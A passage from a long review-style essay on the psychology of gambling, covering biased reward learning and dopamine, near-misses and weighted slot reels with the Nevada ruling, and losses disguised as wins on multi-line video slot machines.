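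Let α₊ be the learning rate after a good surprise and α₋ the rate after a bad one. A game pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing. The learner's estimate V goes up by α₊ × (R − V) after a win and down by α₋ × V after a loss. It stops drifting when the two balance on average:

p × α₊ × (R − V) = (1 − p) × α₋ × V

Writing k for α₊/α₋, the weight of good surprises relative to bad ones, and solving for V gives

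V = kpR / (kp + 1 − p)

An unbiased learner has k = 1, so V equals pR, the true average. In Clark's game, R is 50 pence and p is one sixth, so V is 8.3 pence for this learner. For a learner who weights good surprises twice as heavily as bad ones, V is 16.7 / 1.17, or 14.3 pence.

If the reward is certain, p is 1 and the formula gives V = R for any k. The learner's estimate rises to the correct value and stays there, because there are no bad surprises to underweight. Someone with this bias would therefore value their wages or a vending machine correctly and misjudge only gambles. The error is greatest for long shots, as the table shows for a learner with k = 2.

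| Prize | Chance of winning | True average | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3p | Certain | 8.3p | 8.3p |
| 16.7p | 1 in 2 | 8.3p | 11.1p |
| 50p | 1 in 6 | 8.3p | 14.3p |
| £8.33 | 1 in 100 | 8.3p | 16.5p |

A much smaller bias would do. At a stake of 10p, Clark's game looks worth playing to anyone whose k is above 1.25.

Once the estimate has settled, this learner expects 14.3p a play but gets 8.3p on average, 6p less than expected. The weighted errors cancel but the raw ones no longer do, so a player like this would be disappointed repeatedly without ever lowering their opinion of the game.

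The squashed dips in dopamine firing could produce such a bias. If the brain didn't correct for the squashing and treated bad surprises as a sixth of their size, k would be 6 and the game would seem to be worth 27.3p. Niv and colleagues argue that the brain must correct for it somehow, or it would learn the wrong values. Connections between neurons might respond more strongly to a dip than to a burst, or another chemical, perhaps serotonin, might signal bad surprises. Since most people would not pay 25p to play this game, the correction can't be far off. But if it fell slightly short in some people, their k could rise above 1.25.

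Animals don't generally seem to have a strong bias of this sort. In *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of animal and human research, Quertemont and Anselme (2026) conclude that animals almost never prefer an uncertain reward to a certain one when they can choose. The pigeons that gave up food for an informative red light are an exception. A learner with k below 1 would behave as animals usually do. At k = 0.5, it would value the one-in-six game at only 4.5p.

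### Uncertain rewards and wanting

Uncertainty might also make a game's cues more attractive without changing how much players expect to win. The idea comes from incentive sensitisation, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's theory of drug addiction, which separates wanting from liking. According to this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug, so users want it more without necessarily enjoying it more. Zack and colleagues propose that years of unpredictable rewards have a similar effect on gamblers.

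They compare gambling with David Redish's model of addiction. In his model, a drug triggers dopamine directly, so the brain registers a better-than-expected outcome every time, however well the user predicts the effect. The drug's learned value therefore keeps rising. An uncertain win also triggers dopamine every time, but the comparison is incomplete because losses pull an unbiased learner's estimate back down. For gambling to escalate like a drug, losses must count for less than wins, or the dopamine bursts after wins must leave behind some change, such as sensitisation, that the dips after losses don't undo.

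Most of the evidence comes from rats. Usually, a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds and then food arrives, whatever the rat does. Some rats wait by the food dish. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff, press or bite it, which researchers take as a measure of how much they want the cue. Heck and colleagues report that the dopamine burst shifts from the food to the lever in sign-trackers but not in the rats that wait at the dish, although both groups learn equally well that the lever means food. If dopamine carried only reward prediction error, the burst should shift in both groups.

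Making the food unreliable strengthens this attraction. Patrick Anselme, Mike Robinson and Berridge reported in 2013 that uncertain rewards increased sign-tracking. In later experiments by Robinson's group, which Zack and colleagues describe, some rats could not predict the lever's position, the amount of food or whether any food would come. Over time these rats went from looking at the lever to approaching, sniffing and finally biting it, while rats with reliable food did not. The rats with uncertain rewards also became more willing to approach a lever in an exposed part of the box. The experimenters had assigned the rats to groups at random, so the uncertainty must have caused the difference.

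The effect can last, as in an experiment Heck and colleagues describe. Rats went through periods of high, moderate and low uncertainty in different orders, and those that started with high uncertainty kept responding more vigorously to the cues, whatever came later. This recalls Skinner's point about the con man, though the early experience that mattered for the rats was unpredictability rather than a run of wins.

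Zeeb and colleagues compared fixed and variable ratios by training rats to poke their noses into a hole for a sweet solution, which arrived after either a fixed or an unpredictable number of pokes, with no lights or levers to signal it. The rats on the unpredictable schedule later made riskier choices in a rat gambling task than the rats on the fixed schedule. They were also more active after a dose of amphetamine, a common sign of a sensitised dopamine system. Mascia and colleagues measured dopamine directly and found that rats with the same kind of unpredictable training released more of it in response to amphetamine. These rats also gave themselves more of the drug when they could.

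These are the best reasons for thinking that unpredictable rewards can change a brain, but it is less clear what they change. Heck and colleagues point out that an unreliable lever predicts less food, so under a simple theory of wanting it should be less attractive. They suspect that uncertainty is partly a stressor that makes animals try harder, and that stress hormones may raise dopamine indirectly. They also discuss the possibility that the animals are exploring in the hope of finding a better predictor. In one direct test of dopamine release, Hernandez and colleagues gave rats predictable or unpredictable electrical stimulation of the brain and found no difference in dopamine levels.

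People show a milder version of the effect that falls short of a compulsion. In the experiments that Heck and colleagues review, cues for uncertain rewards drew people's attention more strongly than other cues, even when looking at them made people worse at the task.

### Parkinson's drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients with no earlier gambling problem develop one while taking these drugs. Zack and colleagues mention pramipexole as one drug linked to this problem.

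This is stronger evidence about cause than most brain scans can provide. The drug comes before the gambling, and doctors prescribe it for movement problems, so the patients are not gamblers who sought it out. The evidence is still weaker than an experiment would give, because Parkinson's disease and its other treatments also alter the dopamine system. It also doesn't show that dopamine drives ordinary gambling problems, since a pill acts all day rather than for a moment, as a win does.

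Such a drug could plausibly create the learning bias described above. Zack and colleagues suggest that a raised background level of dopamine may hide the brief pauses that signal a missing reward. An agonist should have much the same effect, because it keeps stimulating the receptors while the neurons are silent. If it halved the effect of every bad surprise, an otherwise unbiased learner would come to value the 50p game at 14.3p.

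The experimental evidence only partly fits the theory that underweighted losses lead to riskier choices. Riba and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of pramipexole, and the volunteers made riskier choices, as the theory predicts. But their brains also responded less to unexpected wins. Zack and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary wins become unsatisfying and only big ones satisfy, which would explain the riskier choices without underweighted losses.

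The effects of blocking dopamine receptors are equally hard to interpret. Tremblay and colleagues had people play a real slot machine after taking either a placebo or a low dose of haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. On the placebo, healthy players tended to bet more after a larger win, but people with gambling disorder did not do so consistently. Haloperidol restored this pattern in those with the disorder. Since a win doesn't help predict the next spin, it isn't obvious that the drug made them play more sensibly.

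### Scans of gamblers' brains

Positron emission tomography (PET) can estimate dopamine release in living people, but only over many minutes, not for each spin. Zald and colleagues used it on healthy volunteers who won money either on every fourth trial or unpredictably on one trial in four. Only the unpredictable wins produced a significant rise in dopamine release in the striatum, as the popular account would predict. This experiment is the closest human counterpart to Ferster and Skinner's switch between fixed and variable ratios.

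Lidstone and colleagues told Parkinson's patients that they had a 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving their real medication, then measured their dopamine response to a placebo. The response was reliable only at 75%, whereas a response driven by uncertainty should have been greatest at 50%.

Boileau and colleagues tested for sensitisation in people with gambling disorder by giving them amphetamine and scanning their brains. The gamblers released more dopamine than healthy volunteers did, which matches the heightened release in the rats given unpredictable rewards. The gamblers who released more dopamine also bet faster on a gambling machine. The result supports Zack and colleagues' theory, but the gamblers may have had more reactive dopamine systems before they started gambling.

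Functional MRI is faster but measures blood flow instead of dopamine, and its results are mixed. *Computational modeling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* (Zühlsdorff, Verdejo-Román and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which part of the prefrontal cortex that handles reward was less active in people with gambling disorder, and one in which several reward-related areas were more active when they made risky choices. The tasks differed, so these findings don't directly contradict each other, but they show that gamblers' reward systems can't be described simply as overactive or underactive.

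Their own study shows how much the results can depend on the analysis. Eighteen people in treatment for gambling disorder and 18 healthy volunteers chose repeatedly between two coloured patterns. One was correct 85% of the time and the other 15%, and the two occasionally swapped without warning. An earlier analysis had found that the gamblers were more likely to keep choosing the old pattern by mistake after a swap. Zühlsdorff and colleagues fitted learning models to the same data, including some with separate learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded trials. They expected the gamblers to show more "stickiness", a tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome, but found less.

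In the scans, activity in the cingulate gyrus and amygdala followed expected reward more strongly in the gamblers than in the volunteers. This suggests that the two groups differ in how they represent what a choice is worth, but not that gamblers give good surprises the extra weight that would make a losing game attractive. With 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a bias as small as a ratio of 1.25. The feedback was also simpler than in real gambling. Participants saw a green smiling face for a correct choice and a red sad face for a wrong one, whereas many losing spins on a slot machine look much more encouraging than a sad face.

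## Near-misses

A near-miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. In Clark's one-in-six game, a player who knows the odds has a reward prediction error of −8.3p after every loss, whether the reel stopped one picture away from a match or three. A near-miss doesn't help predict the next spin either. Pisklak and colleagues explain that a modern machine runs through about 4.3 billion numbers at roughly a thousand a second, and the number it reaches at the moment of the bet determines where the reels stop. So if near-misses keep people playing, it isn't because they give any information about money.

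### How a machine can show extra near-misses

On an old mechanical slot machine, the reels decided the result. Three reels with 22 stops each had 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 combinations, so a jackpot could never be rarer than one in 10,648 plays. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit. A computer draws a random number for each reel and looks up the stop assigned to that number, and the reel displays that stop. With 64 numbers for 22 stops, a designer can give some stops several numbers and others only one. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) quotes the patent's description of a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

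Harrigan reproduces one such reel. Each of its two Double 7s, a high-paying symbol, has one number out of 64. Each blank directly above or below a Double 7 has four. The payline is the line across the window where symbols count.

| | If all 22 stops were equally likely | With the 64 hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Double 7 on the payline | 2 in 22 (9%) | 2 in 64 (3%) |
| Double 7 just above or below it | 4 in 22 (18%) | 16 in 64 (25%) |
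| Appearances beside the payline for each one on it | 2 | 8 |

If all three reels worked this way, someone who counted their symbols would estimate the chance of three Double 7s at 1 in 1,331, but the real chance would be 1 in 32,768. For every such jackpot, there would be about eight plays on which the first two Double 7s landed on the payline and the third stopped one position off. In another of Harrigan's examples, a reel with 72 numbers, the top symbol appears beside the payline ten times as often as on it.

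Manufacturers defended the hidden numbers as a way to offer bigger jackpots. Harrigan replies that designers could make jackpots rare without adding the extra near-misses, which come from "clustering" numbers on the blanks beside a jackpot symbol. The jackpots weren't always big, either. In the four games whose jackpots Harrigan could find, a one-coin bet won at most 1,000 credits, a prize that could easily have been offered on an ordinary 22-stop machine.

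### The Nevada ruling

When Nevada's regulators first considered hidden numbers in 1983, Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, warned them that "phantom" jackpot symbols would appear beside the payline more often than they should. He called this false advertising, but added that IGT would certainly want to do it too if the state allowed it. The regulators approved the hidden numbers unanimously.

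Universal, a Japanese-owned company, then went further. Its machines first determined whether the player had won. If not, they picked a losing display from a table, and many of those displays had jackpot symbols on the payline itself. After hearings in 1988 and 1989, the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 that this was too misleading and ordered Universal to alter its machines, which made up nearly 10% of the state's 122,000 machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal's lawyer argued that its competitors were doing the same thing above and below the payline. Pike, again representing IGT, admitted to "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline but said that IGT hadn't "toyed with the pay line".

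The distinction affects whether a player can learn the true odds. Ed Allen, who ran the regulator's electronics division, told the commission that a careful player should be able to work out the odds by counting winning symbols on the payline over many plays. This works on the weighted reel above, despite the clustering. A Double 7 lands on the payline once in 32 spins, and cubing that figure gives the true odds of three in a row. On Universal's machines, the same count would have made the jackpot look more likely than it was. Few players are likely to keep such a tally, however.

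Nevada's new rule prohibited any "secondary decision" that changes the display after the computer has determined the result, but left clustering legal. When Harrigan was writing, Ontario's draft standards let a jackpot symbol appear beside the payline up to 12 times as often, on average, as on it. Australia and New Zealand banned displays that improperly indicate a near-miss.

### Ratings and brain scans

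Clark's laboratory game had no weighting of this kind. Of the six positions on the right-hand reel, one is a match, two are next to it and three are further away. Chance would therefore produce wins on 1/6 of plays, near-misses on 2/6 and full misses on 3/6, and the experimenters fixed the sequence to give those proportions.

Clark and colleagues recruited 40 students with an advert that asked whether they enjoyed gambling. Each student played 60 rounds. In half of them the student chose the picture on the left reel, and in the other half the computer chose it and the student pressed a key to confirm. After each spin, the students rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue.

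When students chose the picture themselves, they disliked near-misses more than full misses, but near-misses made them keener to continue. When the computer chose it, near-misses made them less keen. Students also rated their chances of winning higher when they chose the picture, although the choice had no effect on the odds.

The type of near-miss mattered too. On rounds where students had chosen the picture, their wish to continue was 0.18 standard deviations above their own average if the matching picture stopped just past the payline, and 0.19 below it if the picture stopped one position short.

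The researchers then scanned 15 other volunteers, who played 180 rounds each. Wins activated the striatum, the midbrain and the insula, a region that helps monitor the state of the body and seems to be involved in drug craving. Near-misses activated the striatum and insula more than full misses did. The insula's response was stronger in volunteers who scored higher on a questionnaire about gambling beliefs, such as the belief that a player can predict when a win is due.

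The comparison was with full misses, so it doesn't show that the brain treats a near-miss as a win. A response in the same regions could be weaker than the response to a win or mean something different. The striatum responded to near-misses whether the volunteer or the computer had chosen the picture, but near-misses had raised the first group's wish to continue only when they had chosen it themselves. So the striatal response alone can't explain the increase. Activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps animals use past results to guide their next choice, matched the ratings better. It was higher after near-misses than after full misses when volunteers had chosen the picture, and tended to be lower when the computer had.

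*Gambling severity predicts midbrain response to near-miss outcomes* (Chase and Clark, 2010), a follow-up study of regular gamblers, found that near-misses produced a stronger response in the dopamine-rich midbrain in people with more severe gambling problems. Severity did not predict the response to wins. According to Scientific American's *Almost winning is just as exciting for problem gamblers*, the result held after the researchers accounted for the gamblers' other clinical conditions, but they scanned only 20 people. A team at Radboud University later compared 22 pathological gamblers with 22 healthy people and also found a stronger response to near-misses in the gamblers, according to PsyPost's *Nearly winning is more rewarding in gambling addicts* (2016).

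As with the scans in the previous section, the stronger response could be a cause or a result of the gambling. In *Shifts in reinforcement signalling while playing slot-machines*, Shao, Read and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers and found weaker positive signals after near-misses in the more impulsive ones. Impulsive people are more prone to gambling problems, so this result makes it harder to treat a stronger response as a simple warning sign.

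### Do near-misses prolong play?

Clark's students said they wanted to continue, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have. Researchers usually cite two other experiments as evidence that near-misses make people play longer. Pisklak and colleagues find serious problems with both.

In the first, published in 2001, Kassinove and Schare gave people 50 plays on a simulated machine that produced near-misses 15%, 30% or 45% of the time. Wins and near-misses then stopped, and the players could continue for as long as they liked. The 30% group made an average of 10.3 further plays, compared with 5.9 in the 15% group and 6.7 in the 45% group. In every group the standard deviation was larger than the average, and since nobody can make fewer than zero plays, a few very persistent people probably pulled the averages up. It is also puzzling that near-misses would affect how long people played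 after the near-misses had stopped.

*Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still repeats the idea that 30% is the ideal near-miss rate. But MacLin and colleagues saw the most persistence at 45%, though the difference could have been due to chance. Ghezzi and colleagues found an effect in only one of three experiments, where the most effective rate was 66%.

The other experiment, by Côté and colleagues in 2003, has a more obvious flaw. Players began with 48 plays that included 12 near-misses and 9 wins. Every win came right after a near-miss, so the chance of winning was 75% after a near-miss and zero after any other result. The wins then stopped, and players who still saw near-misses kept playing longer than players who didn't. But unlike on a real slot machine, a near-miss in this game had meant that a win was probably coming, so they had good reason to continue.

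Pisklak and colleagues ran their own test on pigeons. Three circles lit up from left to right after each peck, and three reds meant food. Two reds followed by an unlit circle made a near-miss. They compared this with a "far miss", an unlit circle followed by two reds, which had the same amount of red but showed a loss from the first circle. Once the birds had learned the game, the experimenters stopped the food and replaced every win with either a near-miss or a far miss. Eight pigeons went through both versions. They averaged 613 pecks with extra near-misses and 784 with extra far misses. In a repeat with blue circles in place of the unlit ones, the averages were 678 with extra near-misses and 573 with extra far misses. Pecking was lower with near-misses in the first test and higher in the repeat, and neither difference was statistically significant.

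The human version was much bigger, with 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents and a win paid 40 cents. The wins stopped after 300 plays, when 178 students were still playing. Those who then saw extra near-misses did not continue for reliably longer or shorter than those who saw extra far misses. This is weak evidence against an effect, since the data favoured "no difference" by only about 2.4 to 1.

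A third experiment casts doubt on the method. Eight more pigeons learned that one colour always came before food, and they pecked at it eagerly even though pecking had no effect. When the food stopped, the birds persisted equally long whether that colour appeared on 80% of trials or 20%. Pisklak and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are a poor way to find out whether a signal encourages play. That is a fair criticism of the two classic experiments, but it applies equally to their own failure to find an effect, because we shouldn't expect a near-miss to prolong pecking much when even a reliable sign of food didn't.

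Sundali and colleagues analysed the records of 36 people at electronic roulette terminals in a casino. They found no sign that near-misses affected how long people played or how many bets they placed, though this is limited evidence.

### Faster spins, bigger bets and scratch cards

Someone who plays faster or bets more could lose more money in the same amount of time. Pisklak and colleagues suggest that near-misses might affect bet size without affecting persistence. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) tested whether near-misses affect speed of play and bet size. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later, and recruited volunteers online to play a simulated three-reel machine. One play in three ended with two matching symbols followed by a different one.

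| Volunteers | What the researchers measured | After a near-miss, compared with a full miss |
|---|---|---|
| 169 | Ratings | Players wanted to continue more and felt better |
| 148 | Ratings, in a repeat | Players again felt better |
| 170 | Time before the next spin | Players spun sooner |
| 172 | Size of the next bet | Players bet more |

This is the best evidence that near-misses affect what people do. For illustration, a player who spun 10% faster and bet 10% more would lose 21% more per hour on average, but a statistically significant effect can be small. Clark worked on both this project and the 2009 experiment, so the newer study isn't an independent replication. The researchers changed their planned analysis of bet size because the data weren't normally distributed, as they report in their *Open Practices Disclosure*.

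In 2009, students found near-misses more unpleasant than full misses. The researchers expected the same result in a later study, but two separate groups found near-misses more pleasant. The machines were different, and two matching symbols in a row may be nicer to see than a single picture sliding out of place. The later result suggests that near-misses can encourage people without upsetting them.

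The evidence about behaviour from scratch cards is less encouraging. Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Scratch Card Near-Miss Outcomes Increase the Urge to Gamble*, gave 137 students two cards each. Everyone won $5 on the first. The second was either a near-miss, with two of the three symbols needed for the top prize, or an ordinary loss. The students then rated their urge to gamble from 0 to 100 and decided whether to spend their $5 on another card.

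The near-miss group reported a stronger urge to gamble, averaging 35 compared with 26 for those who had seen an ordinary loss. But only 16% of the near-miss group bought another card, compared with 21% of the ordinary-loss group. So few students bought a card that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, near-misses could still raise purchases by up to eight percentage points. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which charged $2 for the extra card, near-misses also increased the urge to gamble without significantly increasing purchases.

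Each student saw only one near-miss, whereas real cards often contain several. Spending everything you have just won is also a bigger decision than pressing a button slightly sooner. Near-misses may influence small, quick choices but have little effect on the decision to stop. That would reconcile most of these results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Why a near-miss might encourage anyone

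Skinner's explanation was that players learn to like the sight of a jackpot because money comes with it, and some of that liking carries over to anything that looks similar. Rats seem to make a related mistake. Pisklak and colleagues describe an experiment by Winstanley and colleagues in which rats pressed one lever to start a round and another to collect food if they had won. Trying to collect after a loss led to a delay, but the rats did it more often when the loss looked more like a win. However, near-misses did not make them start more rounds once the wins had stopped.

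The evidence on how long people pause between spins is contradictory. Gamblers tend to pause after a win, much as pigeons pause after a meal. *Near Misses in Slot Machine Gambling Developed Through Generalization of Total Wins* (2016) reports that 12 college students also paused for longer after losses that looked more like wins. Palmer's volunteers, however, spun sooner after such losses. Resemblance to a win also doesn't explain why it would matter who chose the picture, since the reels look the same either way.

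Frustration would explain why people speed up after a near-miss. In Amsel's theory, an animal that misses an expected reward responds more vigorously, especially if it was close to the goal. This fits the results from Clark's students quite well, because the near-misses they found most unpleasant, those on pictures they had chosen, were also the ones that encouraged them. But Palmer's volunteers found near-misses relatively pleasant and still spun sooner after them, which the theory explains poorly.

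Sharman and Clark (2015), in *Mixed Emotions to Near-Miss Outcomes*, offer further evidence against the idea that near-misses encourage gambling by disappointing people. They had 77 students bet 20p a spin for a £1 prize, always on a picture the students had chosen. When the picture stopped just short of the payline, students rated their wish to continue at 45.4 out of 100, compared with 41.9 after a full miss and 49 after a win. These near-misses were no more unpleasant than full misses. Pictures that rolled past the payline were more unpleasant but did not increase the wish to continue. So the disappointment and the encouragement came from different near-misses, which is hard to explain if one causes the other.

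Sharman and Clark suggest that when a reel stops short, it is easy to imagine it moving a little further, whereas a reel that has gone too far would have to turn back. But in 2009, the near-misses that rolled past were the encouraging ones. The later finding, that stopping short is more encouraging, had already appeared in a 2013 experiment from Clark's group, so it may be more reliable, but a theory that depends on this detail is weakly supported.

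A third possibility is that the important prediction errors happen before the reel stops. Suppose a player of the 50p game watches the right picture approach the payline and comes to think there is an even chance of winning. The expected payout rises from 8.3p to 25p, a good surprise of 16.7p. The reel then stops one position short, and the expectation falls to zero, a bad surprise of 25p:

16.7 − 25 = −8.3

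This is the same total as for a full miss. An unbiased learner who counted both surprises would think no better of the game after a near-miss than after any other loss. But a learner who gave good surprises twice the weight of bad ones, like the one in the previous section, would get

(2 × 16.7) − 25 = +8.3

and the near-miss would make the game look better. Near-misses would then be a way to squeeze an extra good surprise out of a losing spin. This could happen only in players with such a bias, and the evidence that people have one is weak.

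Clark and colleagues object that the reel raises and dashes hopes in the same way whoever chose the picture. That isn't quite right, because students thought they were more likely to win with a picture they had chosen. But higher hopes at the start should make every kind of miss more disappointing, so they don't explain why a near-miss should encourage or discourage people depending on who chose the picture.

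The finding about personal choice best fits Clark and colleagues' suggestion, from the opening section, that players mistake a near-miss for a sign of growing skill. Psychologists call the wider error the illusion of control, an exaggerated belief in one's influence over chance events. Harrigan describes Langer's classic demonstration from 1975. Langer sold raffle tickets and let half of the buyers choose theirs. When she later asked to buy the tickets back or swap them for tickets in a raffle with better odds, people who had chosen their ticket valued it more highly, although both groups understood that the draw was random.

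On Clark's six-picture reel, the average distance from a match is 1.5 positions, and practice doesn't reduce it. A near-miss is one position away, which is closer than average, so a player who treated the game as one of skill, like darts, would take it for progress. That makes sense only if the player chose the picture. When the computer chooses it, a close result is no evidence of the player's skill, and the player may be left with only the disappointment.

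Direct evidence for this explanation is harder to find. Stange and Dixon asked students how much control they believed they had over gambling, but their answers predicted neither who bought another card nor how much a near-miss increased the urge to gamble. Sharman and Clark also found no link between gambling beliefs and responses to near-misses. Participants in both studies were mostly students with little gambling experience, and few in Stange and Dixon's study believed strongly that they had control. A better test would be to ask players to estimate their chances of winning just before each spin. If a near-miss feels like improvement, their estimates should rise after one, but only when they choose the picture themselves.

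Most slot machines don't let players choose a symbol, so any illusion of skill must come from something else, such as timing a button press. Some machines have a stop button that lets players halt the reels early. Stange and Dixon cite a study of these buttons in which players who took near-misses as a sign of skill, or of an imminent win, also tended to believe more strongly that they had control over the game.

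## Modern slot machines: disguised losses, speed and absorption

Near-misses still look like losses, but modern slot machines also produce losses that look and sound like wins. Players can bet on many lines at once, and the machine signals a win whenever any line pays, even if the player gets back less than they staked. Psychologists call this a loss disguised as a win.

### How a multi-line machine works

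A video slot machine typically has five reels, each showing three symbols. Paylines run straight or zigzag across the screen, and a line pays when it contains enough matching symbols. As on older machines, random numbers determine where the reels stop. According to *The maximum rewards at the minimum price* (Harrigan, Dixon and colleagues, 2011), the machine divides a random number by the number of symbols on the reel, then adds one to the remainder to get the position where the reel stops. On a reel with three symbols, 326,789 leaves a remainder of 2, so the reel stops at its third symbol.

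The return to player is the average share of stakes that a machine pays back, and volatility is how widely the results scatter around that average. Two machines with a 90% return can feel very different. One might pay 90p on every £1 spin, while another pays £900 once in a thousand spins and nothing on the rest.

Suppose someone stakes 5 credits on each of 20 lines, or 100 credits in all. Three matching symbols land on one line and pay 40 credits, and the other 19 lines pay nothing, so the player loses 60 credits. The machine still flashes the symbols, joins them with a coloured line, and plays a chime while a box labelled "win" counts up to 40.

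This result produces a negative reward prediction error. If the machine has a 90% return, a player who knows this expects 90 credits back, so the error is 40 − 90 = −50. A complete loss gives an error of −90. As in Clark's game, subtracting the stake would not change these errors.

The 40 credits are a good surprise only if the brain responds to something other than the number of credits, such as the celebration. Suppose every celebration counts as 1 and the machine plays one on half of all spins. Each celebration then produces a prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, whether the machine has paid 40 credits or 4,000.

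### More celebrations for the same return

Harrigan and colleagues invented a small game to show how betting on more lines changes the experience of playing. It has three reels with three, three and four symbols, which gives 36 equally likely results. On any one line, four of those results pay, with prizes of 2, 2, 4 and 25 credits. Betting one credit on that line for each of the 36 results costs 36 credits and returns 33, or 91.7%. Every line has the same prizes, so betting on more lines raises the total bet and the total payout in proportion. But different results pay on different lines, so more spins pay something.

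| Lines played, at 1 credit each | Celebrated spins out of 36 | Celebrated spins that lose money | Return to player | Credits lost over 36 spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (11%) | 0 | 91.7% | 3 |
| 3 | 12 (33%) | 6 | 91.7% | 9 |
| 5 | 18 (50%) | 13 | 91.7% | 15 |

Spreading a bet also lowers the volatility. If the game allowed a player to put 5 credits on a single line, the payout would typically differ from its average by about 20.7 credits, compared with 9.0 if the same 5 credits were spread over five lines. The expected loss is 0.4 credits either way, so a player seeking prediction errors should choose the single line.

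Real players tend to do the opposite. Harrigan and colleagues cite interviews with 180 Australian players, many of whom usually bet the minimum on the maximum number of lines. They also cite an experiment in which 83% of people preferred a machine with frequent small payouts to one with rarer, larger ones. A value learner that treated celebrations as rewards would make the same choice, since playing five lines brings a celebration every other spin instead of every ninth. Some players may simply hate to see a winning combination on a line they didn't bet on.

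Lower volatility should make it easier to notice that the game loses money. A player who tracked only the running total would need about 1,850 spins on five lines, or about two and a half hours at five seconds a spin, before the loss was twice what chance would typically produce. On one line, it would take about 9,900 spins, or nearly fourteen hours. The celebrations make the loss harder to notice by drawing attention away from the total.

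Commercial machines behave similarly. Harrigan and colleagues played 5,000 spins of a game called Money Storm on one line and another 5,000 on 20 lines. The machine presented 15.4% of spins as wins on one line and 47.8% on 20 lines, and it returned 90.5% of stakes both times. On 20 lines, 62% of the spins presented as wins lost money. At 2 cents a credit, the player lost $9.50 over the 5,000 spins on one line and $190 over the 5,000 on 20 lines.

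### Are players fooled?

The celebrations do seem to arouse people. In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010), Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues had students with no recent experience of casino slot machines play Lucky Larry's Lobstermania. The students bet $3.75 a spin across all 15 lines, a setting at which 14.2% of spins are wins and 18.4% are disguised losses. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat and is a common sign of arousal. In the 40 students with usable recordings, it rose about as much after disguised losses as after wins, and less after plain losses.

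However, the students' heart rates slowed more after real wins than after either kind of loss. The students were also playing with the experimenters' money. Flashing lights and chimes might make people sweat a little even when they know they have lost.

Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem in *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential* by leaving out the sound. They had 32 people who rarely gambled play 360 spins of a simple slot game at 90 credits a spin. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the reward positivity, a voltage change about a quarter of a second after a result. It is usually larger when the result is good, and some researchers think it reflects positive reward prediction error. The errors in the third column are calculated from the average payout, which was 81 credits.

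| Payout | Profit or loss | Reward prediction error | Average brain response (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90 | −81 | 3.8 |
| 30 | −60 | −51 | 7.3 |
| 50 | −40 | −31 | 8.0 |
| 130 | +40 | +49 | 8.3 |
| 150 | +60 | +69 | 8.3 |
| 450 | +360 | +369 | 9.7 |

The response rose most between a payout of nothing and one of 30 credits. It barely changed between 50 credits, which was a loss, and 130, which was a win. So the response mostly tracked whether the game had paid anything, much like the imagined learner that counts celebrations.

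This result has other possible explanations. Losing 60 credits is better than losing 90, and players who couldn't stop early may have seen their goal as limiting their losses. The screens also looked different, since only the paying spins had matching symbols. Myles and colleagues discuss an earlier card-game study by Peterburs and colleagues, in which players' brains responded to payouts smaller than the stake much as they did to losses, though that game looked nothing like a slot machine.

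Players of the slot game could switch between two versions with identical odds. They switched after 33% of plain losses, 24% of disguised losses and 18% of small wins, so a disguised loss seems to have discouraged them less than a plain loss but more than a small win.

People also overestimate how often they win. In Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues' *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* (2013), players won 28 times on average, but guessed 33 when the sound was off and 36 when it was on. Myles and colleagues list seven studies in which novice or experienced gamblers made this sort of mistake. The mistake is fairly easy to correct, and a short animation explaining disguised losses made players' estimates more accurate in one of those studies. Dixon, Collins and colleagues' *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines* (2015) used negative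 sounds to expose the losses.

It is harder to show that these mistakes keep people playing. Leino and colleagues (cited in Myles and colleagues) analysed 8,636 player accounts in Norway and found that people were more likely to end a session after a plain loss than after a disguised one. But a plain loss is also more likely to use up the last of someone's money, so some of those sessions may have ended because the player had nothing left to bet.

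Feeling rewarded may not keep people playing, either. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), 990 people with experience of online slots could keep a £5 bonus or gamble it at 30p a spin. Those who played were more likely to continue after a loss than after a win, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers also cite a study of more than 40,000 online casino customers in which eight design features explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people made.

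### Speed and the zone

A player's average loss per hour is

stake × share the machine keeps × spins per hour

A player staking £1 a spin on a machine with a 92% return loses an average of about £58 an hour at one spin every five seconds, and about £115 at twice that speed. Fast play also leaves little time to think between bets.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). The designers knew about disguised losses, and Dixon and colleagues quote one who told her that players feel "you're winning all the time, when you're really not". But many of the heaviest players told her they played to stay in what they called the zone, rather than to win. In this state they stopped thinking about time, money, other people and their own worries. A big win could irritate them because it interrupted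 play. One woman described the machine as one of the few places where she felt certain of anything.

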